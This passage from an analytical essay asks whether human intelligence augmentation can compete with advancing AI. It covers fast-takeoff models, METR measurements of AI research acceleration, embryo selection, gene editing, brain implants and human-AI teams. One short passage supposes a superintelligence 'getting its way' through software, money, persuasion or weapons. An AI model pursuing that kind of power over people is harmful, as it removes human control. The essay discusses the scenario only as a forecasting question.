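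Past models give a rough idea of how much efficiency gains can improve an AI's abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. Effective compute combines the chips used with the efficiency of the software. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. Ten doublings would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, which is half of that increase or slightly more when measured in factors of ten. Nobody has seen a step of that size from human level, so whether it would produce superintelligence is a guess.

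Thorstad also disputes that growth would accelerate for a long time, but the argument against augmentation doesn't require it to. Augmented people would be unable to compete after a burst of two or three years, even if progress then levelled off, as long as it levelled off far enough above them.

### The fast-takeoff dilemma

Even a superintelligence would need experiments to learn how the world works, and some experiments are slow. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses this point to argue against a fast take-off, meaning one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks. One example from Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, is developing a new medicine. Chemists need days or weeks to make the compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years, however good the hypothesis is.

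In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis from a pool and tests it. A fraction *q* of the pool is productive. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random, succeeding with probability *q*. Its chance of a productive test is therefore

*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*

and the advantage of a more intelligent agent is the ratio between its chance and the other agent's. Luuk gives a "regular" agent a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast (0.95 ÷ 0.55). If one in a hundred is, it is 8.3 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, its advantage can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

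Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 hypotheses. Some became testable only after the agent had confirmed others, as in a science where discoveries build on one another, and most settings included hypotheses that could never help. He ran each setting 100 times and compared how long the two agents took to make every available gain.

| Setting | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Advantage of superintelligence |
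|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 0 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, but hidden among duds | 3 | 1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research | 9 | 1 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with compulsory approval delays | 9 | 1, longer at ten checkpoints | 2.8 times |
| Physical research | 9 | 100 | 8.9 times |

The top two rows show what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding duds raises the superintelligence's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, but mainly because the regular agent wastes more tests. The superintelligence's own time barely changes, from 12 steps to 13. Intelligence therefore brings a large advantage only where most hypotheses are wrong, and in the physical world, sorting the good from the bad takes slow experiments. An agent that always chose perfectly still needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk argues that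 physical research does not offer both the large advantage and the short wait that the case for a fast take-off depends on.

The ceiling of 9 depends on the values Luuk chose for *β*, which nobody has measured for a working scientist. When he compared the superintelligence with an agent whose *β* was 0.009, the advantage reached 55. The model also assumes that each test takes the same resources whoever runs it, although much of a good experimenter's skill lies in designing one test that settles many questions. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. His claim that any agent, however intelligent, would still have to do some waiting is firmer.

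That point strengthens the case for augmentation in a way Luuk does not discuss. If an augmented researcher had a *β* of 0.45, halfway to the superintelligence's, then in his model the machine could never be more than twice as fast. Augmented people might therefore compete for much longer in slow experimental fields than in mathematics.

Luuk accepts that his dilemma does not hold in purely digital fields, where researchers can run many quick tests. AI research is mostly digital. A small experiment may take hours and a large training run may take months, so the dispute about chips still matters, but no one has to wait for cells to grow. His argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden transformation of the physical world than against the sudden arrival of a superintelligence in a data centre.

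### Measurements from 2026

Until recently, all of this rested on models and historical analogies. Several groups have now measured parts of the process directly.

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to agents. Task length is the time people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the November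 update adds tasks that would take people far longer. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two hours. METR explains that most of its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and that the human times come from capable newcomers, not experts who already know the project. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

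The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

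Agents seem to complete much shorter tasks inside AI companies than benchmark trends predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of agents. For September 2026, the projected length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at around twelve and nine minutes. Some of the gap may come from the comparison, because staff may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and Naam's projection relies on a separate index of benchmark scores. But the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary research contains a good deal that benchmarks leave out.

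Longer horizons show that AI could help with research, but not that research has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether it has. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining data inside the company and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes models from other companies. The METR team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the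 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports these conclusions.

Anthropic also has internal data on how much of its research its model Claude has taken over. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in these data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027. Claude's share of the work would not equal its share of the progress, and the time people need to review the work may limit the pace. A company could also hand over the easiest part of its research quickly and find the rest much harder to hand over.

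Growth in the amount of code is even weaker evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of an argument by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and coding cannot substitute for those things, then even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code. A company that reports a much larger rise either has sped up the other work too or is producing code of little value.

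These measurements show that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but none gives a value for *r*, which determines whether the speed-up would reinforce itself if people added no more chips. Anthropic and its rivals are adding chips, so the question will remain open even if progress keeps accelerating.

### How long the deadline could be

The evidence supports a wide range of dates for superintelligence. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, but warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of research activity because of bottlenecks. METR's simpler timelines model puts 99% automation at around 2032.

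The table combines such dates with different lengths of take-off, as illustrations rather than forecasts. Times run from the end of 2026, and "fast" means a year or less from automated research to superintelligence.

| Automation of AI research | Take-off from there | Superintelligence arrives | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, by extending Anthropic's trend | Fast, with *r* above 1 and enough chips | 2028 | About 2 |
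| About 2032, as in METR's model | One to three years | 2033 to 2035 | 6 to 9 |
| About 2032 | A decade or more, with *r* below 1 or too few chips | 2042 or later | More than 15 |

The 2026 measurements make the top row much harder to dismiss than a year earlier. But they come mostly from well-specified tasks, and the short horizons Naam reports are a reason to keep the other two rows.

The deadline *T* may come after superintelligence arrives. If a superintelligence could get its way through software, money and persuasion, the two might be weeks apart. If it needed new medicines, weapons or factories, it would have to wait for the slow tests Luuk describes, and he expects major experimental advances to take months to years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than particle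 physics or drug development. At ten times the usual pace, a technology that would normally take thirty years would take three. A superintelligence that arrived in 2028 and needed such a technology would get its way around 2031, so *T* would be about five years instead of two.

Three extra years would help people using tools that already work, but would be too short to help the hypothetical implant, which takes twelve years to contribute, or enhanced children, who take thirty. The implant could influence the outcome only if take-off were slow, or if AI took considerably longer to automate its own research than any of these dates suggest. The children would need *T* to exceed thirty years. None of the 2026 measurements suggests that it will, but a low enough *r* would allow it.

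## How fast biology and implants could raise human intelligence

The implant that takes twelve years and the enhanced children who take thirty were invented examples. Estimates for real methods are still rough because most of these methods do not work yet. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) covers an unusually wide range, from gene editing and brain implants to transplanted neurons and software copies of whole brains. It opens with a summary table, but Benson-Tilsen says repeatedly that he made up the numbers in it.

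Benson-Tilsen wants a gain of seven standard deviations, or 105 points on an IQ scale where one standard deviation is 15 points. He estimates that about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. He sets the target so high because he thinks nobody now alive can solve the philosophical problems of making AI safe. He calls most of the milder methods "weaksauce", though someone who only wanted more good scientists would judge them less harshly.

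He starts from an obstacle known as Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without a drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. Any change that does raise intelligence should therefore have a drawback or be one that evolution could not reach. This is a good reason to doubt that a pill will make anyone a genius, but it doesn't rule out every method. A brain that burned more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce, but would hardly trouble most people today. Engineers can use metal and radio, which were never available to evolution. And people can select for intelligence much more strongly than nature did.

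### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of common gene variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests. They can then add up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score. A testing company can calculate the same score for an embryo from a few of its cells, and parents with several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have the highest-scoring one implanted.

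The average benefit is the product of three numbers:

expected gain = *i* × *s* × *r*

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The spread among siblings, *s*, is how much their genes make them differ, in IQ points. The predictor's accuracy within families, *r*, is the correlation between its scores for siblings and their actual genetic potential, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one.

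In their 2014 analysis of embryo selection, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos from the same parents. One way to get this figure is to start with the variance of IQ in the population, which is 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that, the genetic variance is 112.5. The variance among children of the same parents is half of this, or 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it with a perfect predictor would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

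Real predictors fall short of this. The developers of a commercial score published in 2026 tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on a smaller American sample. They estimated that when one sibling's score is one standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling's intelligence is on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher, or 6.7 points. Scores vary only 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the whole population, so the score captures 4.75 points of the 7.5-point spread. This makes *r* about 0.63 and the gain from ten embryos about 7.3 points.

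| Embryos to choose from | *i* | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |

Herasight, a company that sells such tests, estimates a similar gain of six points from choosing among five embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author declares a conflict of interest.

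The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he calculated that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this kind would add only about 6 IQ points. The scores available when he wrote would have added 3 or 4. He pointed out that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

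The 2026 score appears to exceed Gusev's ceiling, but only because its developers corrected for measurement error in the test. The British volunteers answered 13 questions in a few minutes, and such a short test measures intelligence poorly. Without the correction, the gain from ten embryos is 5.8 points, just under Gusev's ceiling. Correcting is reasonable in principle, since genes affect a person's ability and not the random variation in their test scores. But the result then depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is, and the developers kept their algorithm secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the score. A gain of six or seven points is a fair reading of the evidence.

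Most couples would gain less than this because they do not have ten healthy embryos. Some eggs never become usable embryos, freezing destroys some embryos, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from 2016 and 2017. In that model, a score that would add about 3 points in a choice among ten embryos without losses adds only 0.4 to 0.7 points to the children of real IVF patients. If the 2026 score lost the same share, its gain would shrink from 7.3 points to between one and two.

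The selected children are still too young for anyone to have checked the gain. Researchers have only shown that the score predicts differences between siblings conceived in the ordinary way. The score also works less well outside the European populations that supplied most of the data, and is only about two-thirds as strong among African Americans. Committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now, according to Noema's *Optimized Offspring*.

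Parents can already buy embryo screening for IQ, so the lead time *L* is zero. Herasight, one of a handful of companies in the field, screens for IQ as well as disease risks (NPR, 2026). The maturing time *D* is the 20 to 25 years before a child can work as a researcher, so a child conceived today would start in about 2050.

A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. In a group whose average is 7.3 points higher, it would be about one in 170. But only 2 to 3% of American babies are born through IVF. If each of them had been chosen as the best of ten embryos, the number of Americans born that year with IQs above 145 would rise by about 7 to 10%. The effect on the country would be small, at least until many more parents chose IVF or the method grew much stronger.

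### Iterated selection and germline editing

The shortage of eggs limits ordinary selection more than the quality of the predictor does. As the table shows, choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten roughly doubles the gain. Doctors cannot safely collect hundreds of eggs from one woman, so biologists would have to make them in the laboratory from other cells.

They have already done this in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and the stem cells into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups. Human cells have been much harder. In June 2026 the company Conception, which works with Hayashi, announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned cells from a blood sample into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing immature eggs. Ten years after the success in mice, the company has not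 yet brought a human egg to maturity.

Work on sperm has reached a similar stage. The European Animal Research Association's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that human and macaque cells transplanted into mice began the cell division that produces sperm but did not complete it. Companies have nevertheless begun to claim more than this. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) describes scientific and safety problems that remain.

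Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would also allow iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. Biologists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, pick the best embryos, and repeat the process with cells from those embryos. No child would be born until the last round, so a laboratory could complete many generations of selection in much less time than one person takes to grow up. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

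Benson-Tilsen calculated the possible gain from a related method, which selects cells during repeated rounds of the division that makes eggs and sperm. If selection raises the polygenic score by ten standard deviations, and the score's correlation with intelligence is about one-third, intelligence rises by a third as much, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 IQ points. With the correlation of 0.45 reported in 2026, the gain would be 67 points.

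Both figures assume that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range researchers have observed. No one has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average. Selecting the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so a harmful side effect too small to notice at that level could be nine times as large at ten standard deviations. Breeders have pushed chickens' growth far outside its original range, which suggests that large gains are possible, but many of the birds have leg and heart problems.

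Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is giving cells the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. A healthy baby can develop only from a cell with the right marks, and biologists do not fully understand what those marks are or how to restore them after cells have spent months in a dish.

About ten years ago, Branwen guessed that selection among hundreds of embryos was more than five years away and iterated selection more than ten, and neither method exists today. In an older version of the EA Forum entry, the median forecast for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm was in the mid-2030s. Iterated selection would have to come later, because it needs the whole cycle to work repeatedly.

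Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm directly, so it can add variants that neither parent carries. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA and can damage chromosomes. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University avoided this by using base editing, which makes precise changes without cutting both strands (Moran, 2026, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). The embryos were still single cells (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

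Correcting one faulty gene can prevent a disease, but raising intelligence would take many edits. Suppose 10,000 variants influence IQ equally, each has two equally common versions, and together they account for half the variation in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add about 0.15 points, so gaining 15 points would take about 100 edits. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, so an editor could start with the largest, but would have to find them first. The variants in a polygenic score are often only markers that lie near the DNA that affects intelligence, and editing a marker alone would achieve nothing. This hardly matters for embryo selection, because embryos inherit long stretches of DNA in one piece, so the marker and the causal DNA are inherited together.

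Investors are interested despite this. Preventive, an American start-up, raised almost $30 million in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Two other American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, closed without publishing a breakthrough, one for lack of money and the other after its founders quarrelled. The companies say they want to prevent inherited disease, though some supporters also hope to influence intelligence. A co-founder of Manhattan Genomics has since started Origin Genomics, which is still trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Safely editing a hundred genes at once is a much more distant goal.

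### Changing an adult brain

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. The most ambitious proposal is to edit the same intelligence-related variants into the brain cells of living people. Benson-Tilsen's "optimistic ceiling" for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Getting the editing molecules into enough brain cells is difficult, and they can damage DNA once inside. Many of the relevant genes also have their effects only before adulthood.

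That last problem makes even the upper limit doubtful. Polygenic scores come from people who carried their variants from conception, so the data contain no information about the effect of changing a variant at age forty. If most of the variants act while the brain is forming, editing them later could do almost nothing. The possible gain therefore ranges from zero to Benson-Tilsen's 45 points. Animal experiments could narrow that range, but nobody has done them yet.

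Surgeons might instead add neurons. Benson-Tilsen imagines growing more than 100 million in a dish and transplanting them. Delange (2026) reports in *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* that lumps of human brain tissue grew and connected with the nervous system in mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex. The result makes transplants for brain damage more plausible. But a healthy adult has no missing tissue to replace, so new tissue would have to improve circuits that already work.

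Drugs are the quickest method to try but offer the smallest gains. Bostrom doubted that they would do much, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book. It adds that quite a few supposed smart drugs once looked promising but then received little further study, perhaps because disappointing results went unpublished. Branwen told the guide's author that it would not be surprising if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people an extra 3 IQ points. Even that best-case guess is less than half the calculated gain from choosing the best of ten embryos.

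Preventing harm to the brain has raised intelligence more than any pill has. One participant in the reading group put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 IQ points. Another roughly calculated that falling exposure to lead added perhaps 5 points to American teenagers' IQs between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The gain from lead is nearly as much as embryo selection might add, and it reached a whole population without anyone paying a clinic. That gain can't be repeated where lead levels are already low, and as Benson-Tilsen notes, preventing harm does little to raise the highest level people reach.

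### The bandwidth argument for implants

People take in information faster than they can give it out. A computer can send a book in a fraction of a second, but its user has to type a reply one letter at a time. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces conclude that a faster connection would make people much more capable, and some hope it would let people merge with AI.

Vinge wanted 100 bits per second for stroke patients, and he guessed in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At six characters a word, including the space, a person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 15 bits per second, and Vinge's 100 bits per second equals 1,000 words a minute.

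| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing at 50 words a minute | 5 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 (62 words a minute) | 6 |
| Neuralink cursor control, 2024 | 8 |
| Speaking at 150 words a minute | 15 |
| Reading at 240 words a minute | 24 |
| Vinge's link for stroke patients | 100 |
| Vinge's link to the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |

The Stanford researchers recorded brain activity from a woman who could not speak clearly because of motor neurone disease, and a computer turned her attempts at speech into text. The computer got about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary, so the true rate was lower than the table suggests. A group at the University of California, Davis, later reached about 97% accuracy with another patient, at a slower pace. Neuralink's figure is for its first patient, a paralysed man who moved a cursor by thought. The company reported that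 its own engineers managed about 10 bits per second with a mouse. Cursor choices and English words are different kinds of information, so small differences in the table mean little.

The gap between 15 and 100 matters. A person would have to compose 1,000 words a minute to use Vinge's slower link fully. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people produce only about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube from memory. If the limit is how fast people can decide what to do or say, most of a faster link's capacity would go unused.

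The case for implants is even weaker for input, because screens and eyes already deliver words faster than people can understand them. Bostrom also thought it would be difficult to transfer ideas directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents them in its own way.

Supporters can reply that speech and typing are poor measures of thought. People have images and half-formed ideas that they can't put into words, and an implant might capture some of these. AI could also learn the patterns of brain activity particular to one person, as it already does for speech implants. But engineers train a speech decoder by asking the patient to attempt a known sentence, so they can compare the brain signals with the right answer, and they have no right answer for a half-formed idea.

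Restoring a lost ability is therefore different from adding a new one. The speech and cursor implants read signals that the brain was already sending to muscles and deliver them to a computer instead. This transforms the life of someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person's mouth and hands deliver the same signals at least as fast, without surgery. The trials provide evidence on whether electrodes can stay in a brain for years without causing harm or losing the signal, which enhancement would also require, but almost no evidence on whether an implant could make anybody think better.

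Benson-Tilsen has more hope for connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. Half of the human brain is long fibres that carry signals between regions, which suggests that such communication limits thought. Extra wired connections might ease this limit, and neurons could learn to use them without a programmer having to understand the neural code. Wires might also connect two people's brains. He thinks this would need perhaps a hundred times fewer connections, but doubts it would make either person much better at philosophy.

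He estimates that a major effect on one person's problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while present implants have fewer than 10,000. If engineers doubled the number every two years, getting from 10,000 to a million would take about thirteen years, and getting there from the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's first implants would take about twenty. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter, and current ones kill more than they record. An implant with a hundred times as many electrodes would need a design that does less damage. Merge Labs, a research company launched in January 2026 with money from OpenAI, hopes to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound.

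### Lead times and maturing times

AI could shorten some of these times. If it sped up biological research tenfold, a lead time of ten years might fall to one, though safety trials would take up some of the saving. Faster research would not shorten childhood, so it favours adult methods, which have long lead times and short maturing times. For embryo selection, where *L* is already zero, it could only increase the gain.

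Without such help, only drugs would be ready before a superintelligence that arrived in 2028 or even 2035, and they raise intelligence the least. An implant or adult gene editing might be ready by the 2040s. The other genetic methods would not be ready until around the middle of the century or later.

The table counts years from the end of 2026. The lead times for adult gene editing and germline editing are guesses based on how far each is from a first human trial. The lead time for the implant depends on the doubling rate assumed above.

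| Method | *L* | *D* | *L* + *D* | Possible gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and supplements | 0 | Under 1 | Under 1 | A few IQ points at best | Weak |
| Embryo selection | 0 | 20–25 | 20–25 | 6 or 7 points from ten embryos, less in practice | Scores predict differences between siblings; no results from selected children |
| Selection among 100 or more embryos from laboratory-made eggs | About 10 | 20–25 | 30–35 | 12 points or more | Healthy mice; immature human eggs |
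| Iterated selection | More than 10 | 20–25 | More than 30 | 50 points or more in theory | Human eggs and sperm still incomplete |
| Germline editing for intelligence | More than 10 | 20–25 | More than 30 | About 15 points per 100 edits in a simple model | Precise edits in human embryos |
| Adult gene editing | More than 10 | 1–5 | More than 11 | 0 to 45 points | Delivery to the brain unsolved |
| Implant that improves a healthy person's thinking | 13–20 or more | 1–5 | 14–25 or more | Unknown | Implants restore speech and cursor control |

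## Whether AI tools let people keep up

Implants and gene editing are slow, but most people who augment their thinking today do it with AI. They get a better tool whenever a developer releases a better model, without surgery or waiting for a child to grow up, so the lead time *L* is close to zero. If people improve along with their tools, augmented people might never fall behind AI, and the claim that they could not compete would lose its main support.

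In *The Case for Cyborgs*, the machine-learning researcher Alice Albrecht (2024) proposed integrating people and machines more closely as a path to superintelligence, partly because she believed that language models would soon stop improving. The models kept improving, but the case for partnership can still hold, since a better machine is also a better tool. It holds only if the person keeps adding something, because otherwise the machine would do as well or better alone.

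### How much the human part slows the work

Suppose that AI does a share *f* of a job *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old pace. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* days, so the total speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

However fast the AI becomes, it cannot speed up the whole task by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the original working time spent on steps the AI can speed up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the steps of a program that cannot run in parallel limit how much adding processors can speed it up.

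| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If an AI does 90% of a 40-hour project a hundred times as fast as a person would, its share takes about 22 minutes, while the person's share still takes four hours. Making the AI ten times faster again would save 19 minutes, but giving it half of the person's remaining work would save almost two hours. A rival that had the AI do the whole project would finish in 24 minutes, or 11 times as fast. Companies therefore gain more from removing the person as the AI improves.

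Running several projects at once does not remove the limit on human time. If each project needs four hours of a person's time, one person can handle ten in a 40-hour week, however many the AI could finish.

People could also raise the limit by getting faster. If they do their share *h* times as fast, the limit becomes *h* ÷ (1 − *f*), so doubling their speed would raise it from 10 to 20. In the 40-hour example, that would save two hours, about six times as much as the faster model would. Making people faster therefore helps more when they work with fast machines, as long as they still do some of the work. But they would have to work nine times as fast to finish the project in even twice the time the AI would take alone.

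The formula measures only time, but a slow partnership is still worthwhile if the person improves the result. Chess players have spent longer than anyone else testing whether the person does.

### Human-computer chess

*Towards Solving Chess … and a Technological Singularity?*, an article on Chess.com, quotes Vinge's 1993 suggestion that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he thought too few people had studied what a human player could do with that power. According to *How To Become A Centaur*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov held the first such game in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Players called the teams centaurs.

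The largest tournaments for centaurs, or human-machine chess teams, ran from 2005 to 2008 and let people use computers however they liked. Kasparov later wrote that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the 2005 event against teams that included grandmasters. He credited their skill at directing the programs. The study *Modeling the Centaur* states that the centaurs of those years outperformed the best machines playing alone.

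The moves themselves give a less clear picture. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by these teams with 849 by computers alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge them. When he ranked the performances by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move, teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by average error size, teams did slightly worse than the computers. The human partner probably added something, but the advantage was small enough to depend on how Regan measured it.

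That advantage has since disappeared. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen explains that the human mostly chose between programs when they recommended different moves, and seldom used their own chess judgement. He writes that programs have been too strong for this to make sense for years. He does not say when this changed, but it was some time after the 2008 tournaments. Choosing between programs has recently become useful again because they now play in very different ways, but a program makes the choice. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten systems, each with its own strategy, and the combination played better than the company's AlphaZero alone.

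Gwern Branwen concluded from this history that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because the human soon becomes a liability (summarised in avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). One commenter doubted that anyone could generalise from chess, which has fixed rules and no hidden information. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from it either when they told readers that centaurs, or human-machine teams, were the future.

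This is a fair reply to Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not establish a ten-year rule. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won each one. A company choosing which product to build gets one slow, ambiguous result, so people may stay useful for longer in that kind of work. But they may have less than ten years in fields where AI improves faster than chess programs did.

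### When teams beat the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the same pattern in other tasks. They gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted all 370 results into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive number in this table means the human-AI team did better.

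| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever partner was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In one study, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

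If that is right, a partnership that works well now will stop working when the AI overtakes the person, as happened in chess. The experiments do not show this directly, because they compared different tasks rather than following one task as AI improved. They also predate most of today's AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis with only generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, teams trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of the 2024 analysis, so teams have not clearly become worse, but better AI has not improved them either. Teams did best when people and AI divided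 the work instead of both attempting all of it. The researchers checked only about 30 papers at each step, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

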